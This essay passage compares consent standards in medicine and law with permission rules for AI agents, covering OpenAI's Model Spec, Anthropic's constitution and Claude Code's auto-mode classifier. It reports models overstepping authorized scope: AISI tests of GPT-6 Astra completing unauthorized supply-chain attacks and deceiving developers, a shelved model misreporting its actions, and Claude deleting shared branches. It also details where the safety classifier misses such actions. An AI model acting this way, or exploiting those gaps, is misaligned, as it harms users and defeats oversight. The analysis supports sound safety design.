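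In reply to Pickering and colleagues, Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, drew a related distinction between the true standard, which is the ability that makes a decision the person's own, and the test that doctors use because they can't observe that ability directly. Nobody chooses the true standard, but doctors can choose how strict to make the test. Wrongly accepting Joe's consent usually does little harm, since the operation is good for him anyway, while wrongly accepting his refusal may kill him. The test for a refusal can therefore reasonably be stricter.

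Pugh thinks this ignores the harm of wrongly deciding that a patient lacks capacity. If the surgeon makes that mistake about Joe, he may get an operation he was entitled to refuse. A stricter test would wrongly pass fewer patients but wrongly fail more, a tradeoff like the one in setting an agent's ask threshold, so Pugh prefers better evidence. Pugh adapts an example from the official guidance on English law, in which an old man called Elliot breaks his leg and tells the hospital staff that he won't go back to his care home. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed, or his daughter might report that he was happy there last week. Either would help, but gathering such evidence takes time and can distress the patient, so doctors should save it for serious decisions.

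Wilks objected to this too, arguing that checking less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, as an easier exam does. Pugh replies that an easy exam lets through students who haven't learned the material, but it doesn't make them learn it. That seems right, although the difference won't matter to a student who only wants the certificate.

A fixed standard doesn't solve every problem. Den Hartogh argues that if an investigation finds Joe not competent to refuse, his consent is invalid too, because the authority to make a choice covers both answers or neither. The surgeon would then need a representative's consent even if Joe changed his mind and agreed. But den Hartogh thinks a dangerous option can raise the standard for the choice as a whole.

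English law came close to that position by another route. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. In *Risk and Capacity* (2023), Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin compare two men with identical abilities, one who wants to put a small part of his savings into a risky investment and one who wants to put in nearly everything. The same standard applies to both, but the second man must also understand how a loss would affect his ability to pay for care, so he may lack capacity where the first has it. Because the Act counts the consequences of both answers, consenting and refusing require the same understanding.

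The evidence required in an English court also cannot rise with risk. The Act sets the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities, and the House of Lords ruled in 2008 that this standard is the same however serious the case. According to Shipsides and colleagues, the effort put into finding out whether a patient has capacity can rise. They cite a Ukrainian case in which a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment and his doctors accepted his refusals. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life, because the doctors should have established whether he could make that decision before they acted on it.

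### What should rise when an AI agent acts

Some proposals for AI agents already grade actions by risk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes software that assesses each action when the agent requests it and allows routine, low-risk ones. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts robots' physical actions into three tiers by how reversible they are. Opening a door is reversible, rearranging furniture is partly reversible, and throwing things away is irreversible. Grading an action as high-risk does not settle what it should require. The medical writers were not discussing software, so applying their distinctions here is an extrapolation.

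When the stakes are higher, an agent might need to be surer that the user permits the action, get more specific wording from her, or make sure she better understands what the action will do. These requirements apply differently to deleting files, sending a message and making a payment.

Requiring an agent to be more certain before it takes a riskier action matches the evidence reading in medicine. Every action needs the user's permission, but riskier actions need stronger proof of it. Suppose a user asks her assistant to free up space on her laptop. If it is 90% sure that her request covers a folder of temporary files that her programs will recreate, it can delete them. Being 90% sure is not nearly enough for a folder of photographs. But the assistant can look for better evidence, as Elliot's doctors could. A complete second copy on another disk would support deleting the folder, and a file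 she edited yesterday would count against it.

Looking around for evidence of what the user wants helps less with messages. If she has to tell a colleague, Marta, that she can't finish a report, the agent may be certain that she wants Marta to know but have little idea how apologetic she wants to sound. The sensible way to find out is to show her a draft. With large payments, past behaviour can hardly ever make the agent as sure as the cost formula requires, so it has to get her explicit permission.

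How specific those words must be is a separate question from how sure the agent is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests that users could approve a high-level intent, such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference". That is specific enough for comparing fares. Before the agent buys a ticket that can't be changed, the user should have given at least the route, the dates and a maximum price. A broker's customer must name the security and the amount for much the same reason, so that the decision is hers and not the agent's guess. Likewise, the user should name a folder before the agent destroys the only copy of what is in it. "Tell Marta I'll be late" gives the recipient and the content, and the assistant can choose the wording. If the message is the user's resignation, the wording matters too, and she should see the exact text before it is sent.

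Specific words are also easier to check. The robot paper has a measure called scope creep, the share of currently permitted actions that fall outside the original consent. If an agent now treats ten actions as permitted and the user's consent covered six, scope creep is 0.4. The measure can only be computed if the user was specific enough for someone to list what she allowed. It also weighs all actions equally, so four extra calendar entries score as badly as four extra payments, and a designer would want to combine it with the tiers.

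But a user can be specific and still be mistaken. She may name the photo folder because she believes everything in it is stored online, when the upload failed in March. She may approve a message to Marta without seeing that the reply goes to 400 people, or approve a payment of 210 euros without knowing that the ticket can't be changed. These cases strongly support requiring more understanding as the stakes rise. A prompt that accepts a click from someone who has read nothing lets the standard sink too low, which is the problem Wicclair raised.

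But the agent should not copy Drane's scale and judge whether she understands well enough. The law professor Elyn Saks objected to the sliding scale in 1991 by asking who gets to define harm, and that question is at least as hard to answer when software is the judge. If the photographs show her former husband, she may want them gone for good. The English approach is a better model. When more is at stake, the agent has more consequences to tell her about, and it should explain in plain language what could follow from a yes or a no. For example, the ticket can't be changed, but the fare may go up if she waits. If she knows that no other copy of the photographs exists and tells the agent to delete them, it should do so, however unwise that seems.

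The consequences of the action should trigger the extra care, not the agent's disagreement with the user. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" when she declines the insurance it recommended, but never when she accepts it, treats her the way Joe's surgeon treats Joe.

### Why "stop" can need less than "go"

On Drane's scale, Joe has to meet a higher standard to refuse than to consent, because refusing is the dangerous choice. With an AI agent, going ahead is usually the dangerous choice, so permission to act should have to be clearer than an instruction to stop. An assistant that is about to pay should stop if the user says "hmm, wait", but "hmm, okay" is not clear enough permission to buy a ticket that can't be changed.

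The objections to the medical asymmetry mostly don't apply to this one. Den Hartogh argued that nobody can have the authority to accept without the authority to refuse, but the user has both in full, and only the evidence the agent needs before it acts differs. Pugh's objection to Douglas is also much weaker here, because a doctor who wrongly doubts a patient's refusal may operate on him against his will, while an agent that wrongly doubts a "go" asks a question, and one that obeys a "stop" the user didn't quite mean wastes a few minutes.

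Stopping is sometimes the dangerous choice. Suppose the Lisbon user asks her assistant to move her to an earlier flight. After it cancels the old booking but before it buys the new one, she notices an odd charge and types "stop". If the assistant stops without telling her that she has no seat, she may find out at the airport. If it decides that she can't have understood the situation and buys the new seat anyway, it overrules her, as critics of the sliding scale feared, based on a guess about what she knew. The assistant should buy nothing, tell her immediately that she has no seat and what the new one costs, and try harder to reach her the closer the flight is. Shipsides and colleagues ask doctors to make the same kind of extra effort when a refusal is risky. The designer could have avoided most of the problem by having the assistant secure the new seat before giving up the old one, where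 the airline allows that.

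## What AI developers tell their models to assume

When no product setting covers a step, the model has to judge whether the user permits it, and its developer largely shapes that judgment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a long document about this called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one it calls a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so a sentence about unrequested purchases can affect millions of people.

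### OpenAI's agreed scope

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) accepts that an assistant can't ask for confirmation at every step of a task like booking a trip. The assistant and the user should share a clear *scope of autonomy*, which sets the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the time and money it may spend, the data it may access, and when it must pause. Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a programmer has switched on automatic editing in a coding app. Otherwise the assistant can propose one.

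In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through her saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant asks her to confirm that it should look for non-stop flights, reserve three nights, arrange transfers, spend at most $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. She had not mentioned a budget or a deadline, so her confirmation gives the assistant express authorization for what were only guesses.

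Once the user agrees to a scope, the assistant may not exceed it, even if doing so seems to be in her interest. It must tell her and ask for a wider scope. Every scope also has an expiry time, after which the assistant stops until she confirms a new one, much as a broker's discretion over time and price lapses at the end of the day. The assistant may not hack, deceive or start further agents unless its instructions explicitly authorize it.

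Within the scope, the assistant should still keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can undo itself to steps the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or a trial run, and it should record what it did and how to reverse it. If it is still unsure what the user prefers, it may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result would be acceptable on any plausible reading of the user's wishes and involves no significant risk the user hasn't approved. Presumably these assumptions can fill in details but can't widen the scope, or the strict limits would mean little.

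One of OpenAI's examples takes caution rather far. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended reply offers to show her the newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. The first offer is sensible, because the assistant has to guess which newsletters she reads. But with the second, the assistant is questioning a deletion she explicitly requested. The best argument for asking is that one question covers hundreds of emails, some of which the assistant may have misclassified.

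### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's August 18, 2026 update to its model guidelines mostly concerned other matters, such as conversations with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October 29 version reorganized the guidelines around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it should show her that assumption and let her correct it.

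OpenAI now also tells its model not to treat a forecast of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. This is close to Pallikkathayil's complaint about the borrowed book. Another addition bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which would cover the coding agent that carried on by another route after several refusals.

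Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example of how little a vague instruction authorizes. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but customer service says that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must tell the user that it failed and ask whether she will pay the fee.

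The most debatable change is to the rules on side effects. In 2025 they were at the "root" level, which no user or outside developer can override. OpenAI has now moved them to the "user" level, so a user can switch them off, but only explicitly. The model may not infer from context or the user's history that they no longer care about side effects. Even if a user has approved 20 deletions in a row, the model may not be careless about the next one.

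The change may make little difference to what a user can permit, because she could already widen the scope. Opus, one of Anthropic's models, gave this view when thezvi consulted it, but he regrets the change anyway. The change may matter more for developers who build products on OpenAI's models, because they can also explicitly override user-level rules. The developer of a shopping app could instruct the model not to worry about keeping purchases reversible, and the customer might never see that instruction.

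### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has no equivalent of the agreed scope. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on Claude's judgment of the situation. Anthropic still gives Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as connecting to tools, and wants Claude to put them ahead of general helpfulness.

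Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. It should also hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones.

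Anthropic recognizes that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so it tells Claude to look for ways to ask questions without stopping, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. Claude should take special care before destructive steps, because pausing then is most likely to be worth the delay. This is roughly Horvitz's comparison between the burden of a question and the harm of a wrong guess, but without numbers. Afterwards, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, including its mistakes. If it can't do the task as specified, it should say so and not work around a safeguard.

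Anthropic also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Its principals include Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude must therefore hold back from such an action if it predicts that a user would refuse, even if she has not forbidden it. The rule does not give Claude permission to act whenever it predicts that she would agree. In many of the hardest cases, such as buying travel insurance, the user would probably not object but has not given permission.

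### The Lisbon trip under both texts

Neither company discusses the request "book my trip to the Lisbon conference", but an assistant that followed either company's text would compare fares without asking. It would tell the user about the clashing meeting and leave it unchanged. In a similar case from OpenAI, an assistant may advise a user about a difficult peer but must never message that person on its own initiative.

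The two texts differ over when the assistant asks about the ticket. Under the Model Spec, it would send her a list at the start with the dates, a maximum price, the calendar entry, the insurance if it thinks she may want some, and a deadline. If she agrees to an unchangeable fare of up to 250 euros, it can later buy the 210-euro ticket without asking again. An assistant that follows the constitution would more likely start work immediately and ask just before it pays. By then it can tell her the actual prices of the unchangeable and refundable tickets, but she may have left her keyboard for a meeting.

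One small weakness of strict limits is that they can exclude actions hardly anyone would mind. If the assistant forgot to list the calendar entry, for example, adding it would arguably go outside the scope. OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, so a sensible assistant would word the list broadly enough to cover the entry.

The difference is larger if the agreed list covers only the original booking, and the airline cancels her flight at 2 a.m. and briefly offers a free seat on another. Under the Model Spec, the assistant must contact her and wait, even though taking the seat is plainly in her interest. Like the American emergency rule for human agents, the constitution favours taking the seat, since the step is reversible and she would be unlikely to forbid it. The Model Spec gives the worse result here, though adding one line to the agreed list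 would fix it.

The constitution gives less clear guidance on the 600-euro ticket on another airline. Buying it destroys nothing, and whether 600 euros counts as high stakes depends on her bank balance. Claude might well decide to wait, but a model that read the text loosely could conclude that she would want the ticket. The Model Spec does not allow the assistant to buy it, because the purchase is outside the scope.

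The passport number raises a question of privacy. OpenAI counts sending a user's sensitive data to an outside service as a side effect, and access to data as part of the scope, so the assistant should ask before it searches her mailbox. The October 2026 version, as reproduced by thezvi, has a related example. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and an old order confirmation in its context mentions her severe peanut allergy. The model should ask her whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be wrong to order without mentioning it or to tell the restaurant without asking. She would very probably say yes, but she should decide what a restaurant learns about her health. Without the allergy, her price limit and choice of dish would have been enough for the model to order without asking.

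### Written rules or good judgment

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends giving models detailed written guidance. When a model surprises users, a public text lets them check whether the company intended the behavior. Rules also help when the model has too little information about a user's situation to work out the right answer, and they make its behavior more consistent across similar requests. OpenAI rejects the idea that an intelligent enough model could derive everything from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade values off against each other.

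That last argument is especially strong for permission. Each user decides how much control to give up for convenience, and a more intelligent model can't discover a decision she hasn't made yet.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It makes exceptions where errors would be severe or where predictability matters most. By that standard, large payments and permanent deletions seem to be good candidates for a fixed rule, since users need to know in advance that these won't happen without their permission.

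The two approaches overlap a good deal. CNA likens OpenAI's October revision to Anthropic's approach, while thezvi thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The London list combines the two approaches quite well, because the assistant uses judgment to draft the limits, which work as rules once the user has corrected them.

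### Whether the models comply

OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text. In March, it explained that such gaps can arise because training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the opposite of what the company intended, and can never cover every situation. It also published a set of test scenarios and reported broad improvement across model generations, though a small part of the gain came from judging older models by newer rules.

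The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured overreach more directly. Before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI placed it in simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it completed a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real targets rely on. The tasks did not authorize such attacks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the results were:

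| Model | Runs with a completed, unauthorized attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive software developers or tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. It sometimes continued after AISI explicitly told it that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds.

These rates don't show how often Astra would buy unwanted insurance. AISI tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, on tasks where an attack was a possible way forward, and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour. The rise from one model to the next may also partly reflect skill, since an older model might attempt an attack and fail. If Astra went ahead because it took the targets to be fake, that would break a rule OpenAI kept at the root level in October,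 which requires a model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

AISI's findings about the model's reasoning are more worrying than the rates. Astra sometimes recognized that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. But an agreed scope lists what the agent may do and excludes everything else. An agent that reads it as a list of prohibitions will conclude that nearly anything is allowed, because no user can list everything she doesn't want.

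### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that the company had decided against it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user, and it used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

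Overreaching and misreporting together are worse than either fault alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on honest reports so that a user can find and reverse a step she didn't want. If the model misreports its actions, she may not learn of the step until someone else complains about it. Press accounts of the interview give no failure rates, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 overreached often or only in a few serious cases. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and didn't, which suggests the company took the problem seriously.

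In the same tests, the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps going when a task gets hard.

### Resourceful, but only so far

Jain's comment raises an objection to both companies' texts. The companies want a model to be resourceful and also to ask, and it isn't obvious which should come first when an obstacle is also a limit on the model's permission. If an airline's website rejects the Lisbon user's saved card, a persistent assistant will look for another way to pay and may find her employer's card in the same account.

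Both texts do provide a ranking for the clearest cases. Under the Model Spec, the agreed scope comes before finishing the task, so the assistant must not use the second card unless she agreed to it. The traveller with the $150 fee gets an honest report of failure for a similar reason. Anthropic ranks safety above helpfulness when they conflict, and its rule against high-stakes actions that a principal would prohibit belongs to safety. The objection is stronger for ordinary steps inside a loosely worded task. There OpenAI wants the model to balance its caution about side effects against completing the task quickly and effectively, and gives no weights. (A developer can also give an agent instructions that contradict each other, as with the lab agent that took "continue" as permission to install software.)

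Training probably matters more than the wording of written guidance. If a developer rewards a model only for finished tasks, a well-timed question counts as a failure, and the model learns not to ask even when the guidance tells it to. OpenAI has not said that this happened with GPT-6.1 and is still investigating the cause. Developers can test for laziness and caution separately, because a lazy model stops at hard steps that it has permission to take, while a careful one stops at steps that it lacks permission to take, even easy ones. Training on both kinds of step could reward persistence at the first and a question at the second. This might reduce both unnecessary stopping and unauthorized action, so the trade-off between them may be less strict than it looks.

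In some runs, the instruction was clear and Astra recognized the limit but crossed it anyway. A more precise Model Spec would probably not have stopped it, but a separate check on each action, like the one Anthropic has built into Claude Code, might have.

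## Claude Code: from approving every command to automated review

Claude Code takes many small steps for each request. To fix a failing test, it may read thirty files, edit two, install a missing package and run the tests four times. Anthropic originally had the user approve each edit and command. Since August 2026, a second AI model has made most of these decisions by default, and Anthropic has published a good deal of data to justify the change.

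### Prompts that users almost always approve

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files or run shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

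A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and it is hard to believe that anyone weighs each one.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of whole plans but only 3% of single actions. In Claude Code's *plan mode*, the model studies the project and writes a proposal, and it normally edits nothing until the user approves. The two rejection rates are not quite comparable. According to Anthropic's documentation, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling Claude what to change, so many of these rejections were probably requests for a better plan. A plan for a whole task also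 contains more to disagree with than one command does.

Still, the gap suggests which questions deserve a user's attention. She reads a plan once per task, and it is written in ordinary language about what she wants, which she knows better than the model does. A request to approve a command may be her fiftieth that afternoon, and to answer it properly she has to work out what the code will do.

Many users found their own ways to avoid the prompts. Some run the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what its commands can reach, but they have to reconfigure it for each new capability. Others use a setting that turns off nearly all the checks, and 25% of interactive sessions now start that way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points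 every five weeks.

Few of them had kept their rules narrow. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A user with such a rule still sees occasional prompts and may think she is approving the agent's actions by hand.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

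To find out how well people read the permission prompts they see, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

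The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If Claude Code had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

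Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Turan had to assume a similar decline for the simulated reviewer, whereas this one was measured. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

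The early figure is more surprising than the decline. About five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, far more than Turan assumed. Tiredness can't explain much of that. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the testers couldn't tell what the command would do, a prompt in plain words might have helped them a lot, but Anthropic compared auto mode only with the ordinary prompts. Yan's participants did far better, catching about 60% of overreaching actions. The catch rate in the cost formula evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and the 0.14 from Anthropic's study is one of several values a designer should consider.

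The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose from a mistake, so they may have checked less carefully than a developer whose own customer records were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

More seriously, the trial did not measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's figure for wrong blocks comes from an earlier test on its own employees' work, with different commands.

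The commands in the trial were also clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognize them mainly by knowing what commands do. Overreach is often harder to spot, because a deletion that one user requested can be a disaster for another. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether auto mode can recognize danger than of whether it can tell what a user has permitted.

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that came out ahead, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the margin of 800 to 6 is so wide that these doubts probably don't reverse the result for the average user. They matter more for careful users, because the average is a poor guide to their results.

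### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined actual use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The second score matters because deleting a user's database is overreach only if she didn't ask for it.

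A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, the live database a business depends on. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the technology company Gusto, who turns off auto mode and checks every step by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of the risky work happens there.

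The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also produce a gap by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions and that ten in each contain serious unrequested harm, so the two modes are equally safe. Suppose too that the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, perhaps because an attempt that auto mode blocked still looks alarming. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in about 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic's percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so this explanation remains possible.

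### What auto mode checks, and what it checks it against

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the rules the user has set, except the broadest allow-rules, which it suspends. It then lets through actions that only read, along with edits to files inside the project folder, apart from some protected files. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the *classifier*, a separate model that allows or blocks each one before it runs.

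Most of this order follows from how easily each action can be undone. Reading changes nothing, and programmers usually keep a project under *version control*, which stores earlier versions of the files, so a user can inspect an edit afterwards and undo it. Reading can still expose private material, as a search through the Lisbon user's mailbox would, so Claude Code asks the user before it first reads something outside the project folder.

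The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately strips out Claude's own explanations and most of what its tools return. If the classifier could read Claude's reasoning, Claude might persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Text that a tool fetches can also contain instructions that an outsider has planted there. (The classifier now also receives the file of standing instructions that a project can keep for Claude.)

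Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

Like the Restatement's test for implied authority, the classifier starts from what the principal has conveyed. But a court would also consider the circumstances the agent knew about, and much of what Claude knows comes from tool results, which the classifier never receives.

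### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its models took initiative the user did not intend. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. A *branch* is a separate line of work on the same code, which can be stored on the programmer's own computer or on a server that colleagues also use.

In Anthropic's example of what auto mode should block, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude lists the branches on the server, selects those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Her request doesn't authorize the deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible.

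Another user says "cancel my job", meaning a program she submitted to run on a shared computing cluster. The agent searches the cluster, picks the job whose name is the closest match, and tries to delete it. The user authorized a cancellation, but the agent chose which job to cancel, and it might belong to someone else. Like the customer who tells her broker to buy "something good in energy", she left the choice open, but she thought she had named the job exactly.

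The classifier treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if the choice serves her goal. Taken alone, this rule would leave the agent no incidental authority, since it chooses nearly every step itself. In practice the rule matters mainly for actions that match one of more than twenty block rules, such as those against destroying data, weakening security and changing shared systems. Narrow exceptions allow some common steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists. The agent can therefore take harmless steps that the user never mentioned, but it needs her explicit permission for dangerous ones.

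Those words have to be quite specific. Anthropic's configuration guide says that the user's message must directly describe the exact action Claude is about to take. Several of the company's examples concern a *force-push*, which replaces the shared copy of a branch with the user's version and can erase colleagues' work:

| What the user writes | What Claude then tries | How the classifier treats it |
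|---|---|---|
| "Can we fix this?" | A change that needs permission | As a question, which authorizes nothing |
| "Clean up the repo" | A force-push | Blocks it |
| "You can force-push" | A force-push | Blocks it, because she named no branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | A force-push of that branch | Allows it |
| "Don't push" | An ordinary push, which it normally allows | Blocks it |

The last row shows that a refusal needs less detail than a permission. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction lasts until she lifts it, and Claude can't lift it by concluding that she must have finished her review. A permission covers one action unless she says that it should continue. These defaults fit the earlier argument that "stop" should need less evidence than "go". But the classifier finds the user's restrictions by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may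 shorten a very long conversation and lose the message that contained one. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

The classifier blocks a few actions no matter what the user's messages say. It never approves sending her code or passwords to an outside destination that she hasn't listed as trusted. To send them, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, much as a broker's customer has to sign even when her wishes are clear.

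The check works best when a request contains limits that the classifier can compare with the action. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, which plainly exceeded the request. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed. Claude was finding a way around an obstacle, like the assistant that found the employer's payment card.

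"Cancel my job" is a harder case, even when the agent has done everything right. Suppose the user has only one job on the cluster and Claude found it by looking up her name. She plainly wants that job cancelled, but the classifier doesn't receive the lookup result, so it can't distinguish a job number Claude found from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for protection against planted instructions. Claude can resolve the problem by asking "Do you mean job 4812?", because the user's yes supplies the missing detail.

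Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, so Claude is somewhat less likely to ask before acting. If a user says "clean up old branches", Claude should ideally first ask whether she means only the branches on her computer or also those on the server. Under auto mode, it may instead try a deletion and ask only after it is blocked. The result is the same as asking first if the classifier catches the attempt.

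### What the classifier misses

Before the launch, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls that its employees had made in real work. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 100 harmless calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if wrong blocks are independent. A wrong block usually doesn't interrupt the user, because Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

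Anthropic then tested the classifier on 52 real overreaches, collected from sessions where an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. Auto mode let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%. The collection also includes only overreaches that somebody noticed, and those that people miss may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

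The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and the second reasons at length about only the actions the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overreaches but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed overreaches in exchange for fewer needless interruptions.

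In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but took something in the conversation as approval without checking whether it covered the action's full effect. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code) without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one.

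The painter in *Hogan* could at least point to a repeated practice, which is much better evidence of permission than a single approval. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It now requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, which is meant to address the same weakness, though the classifier must still apply that requirement correctly.

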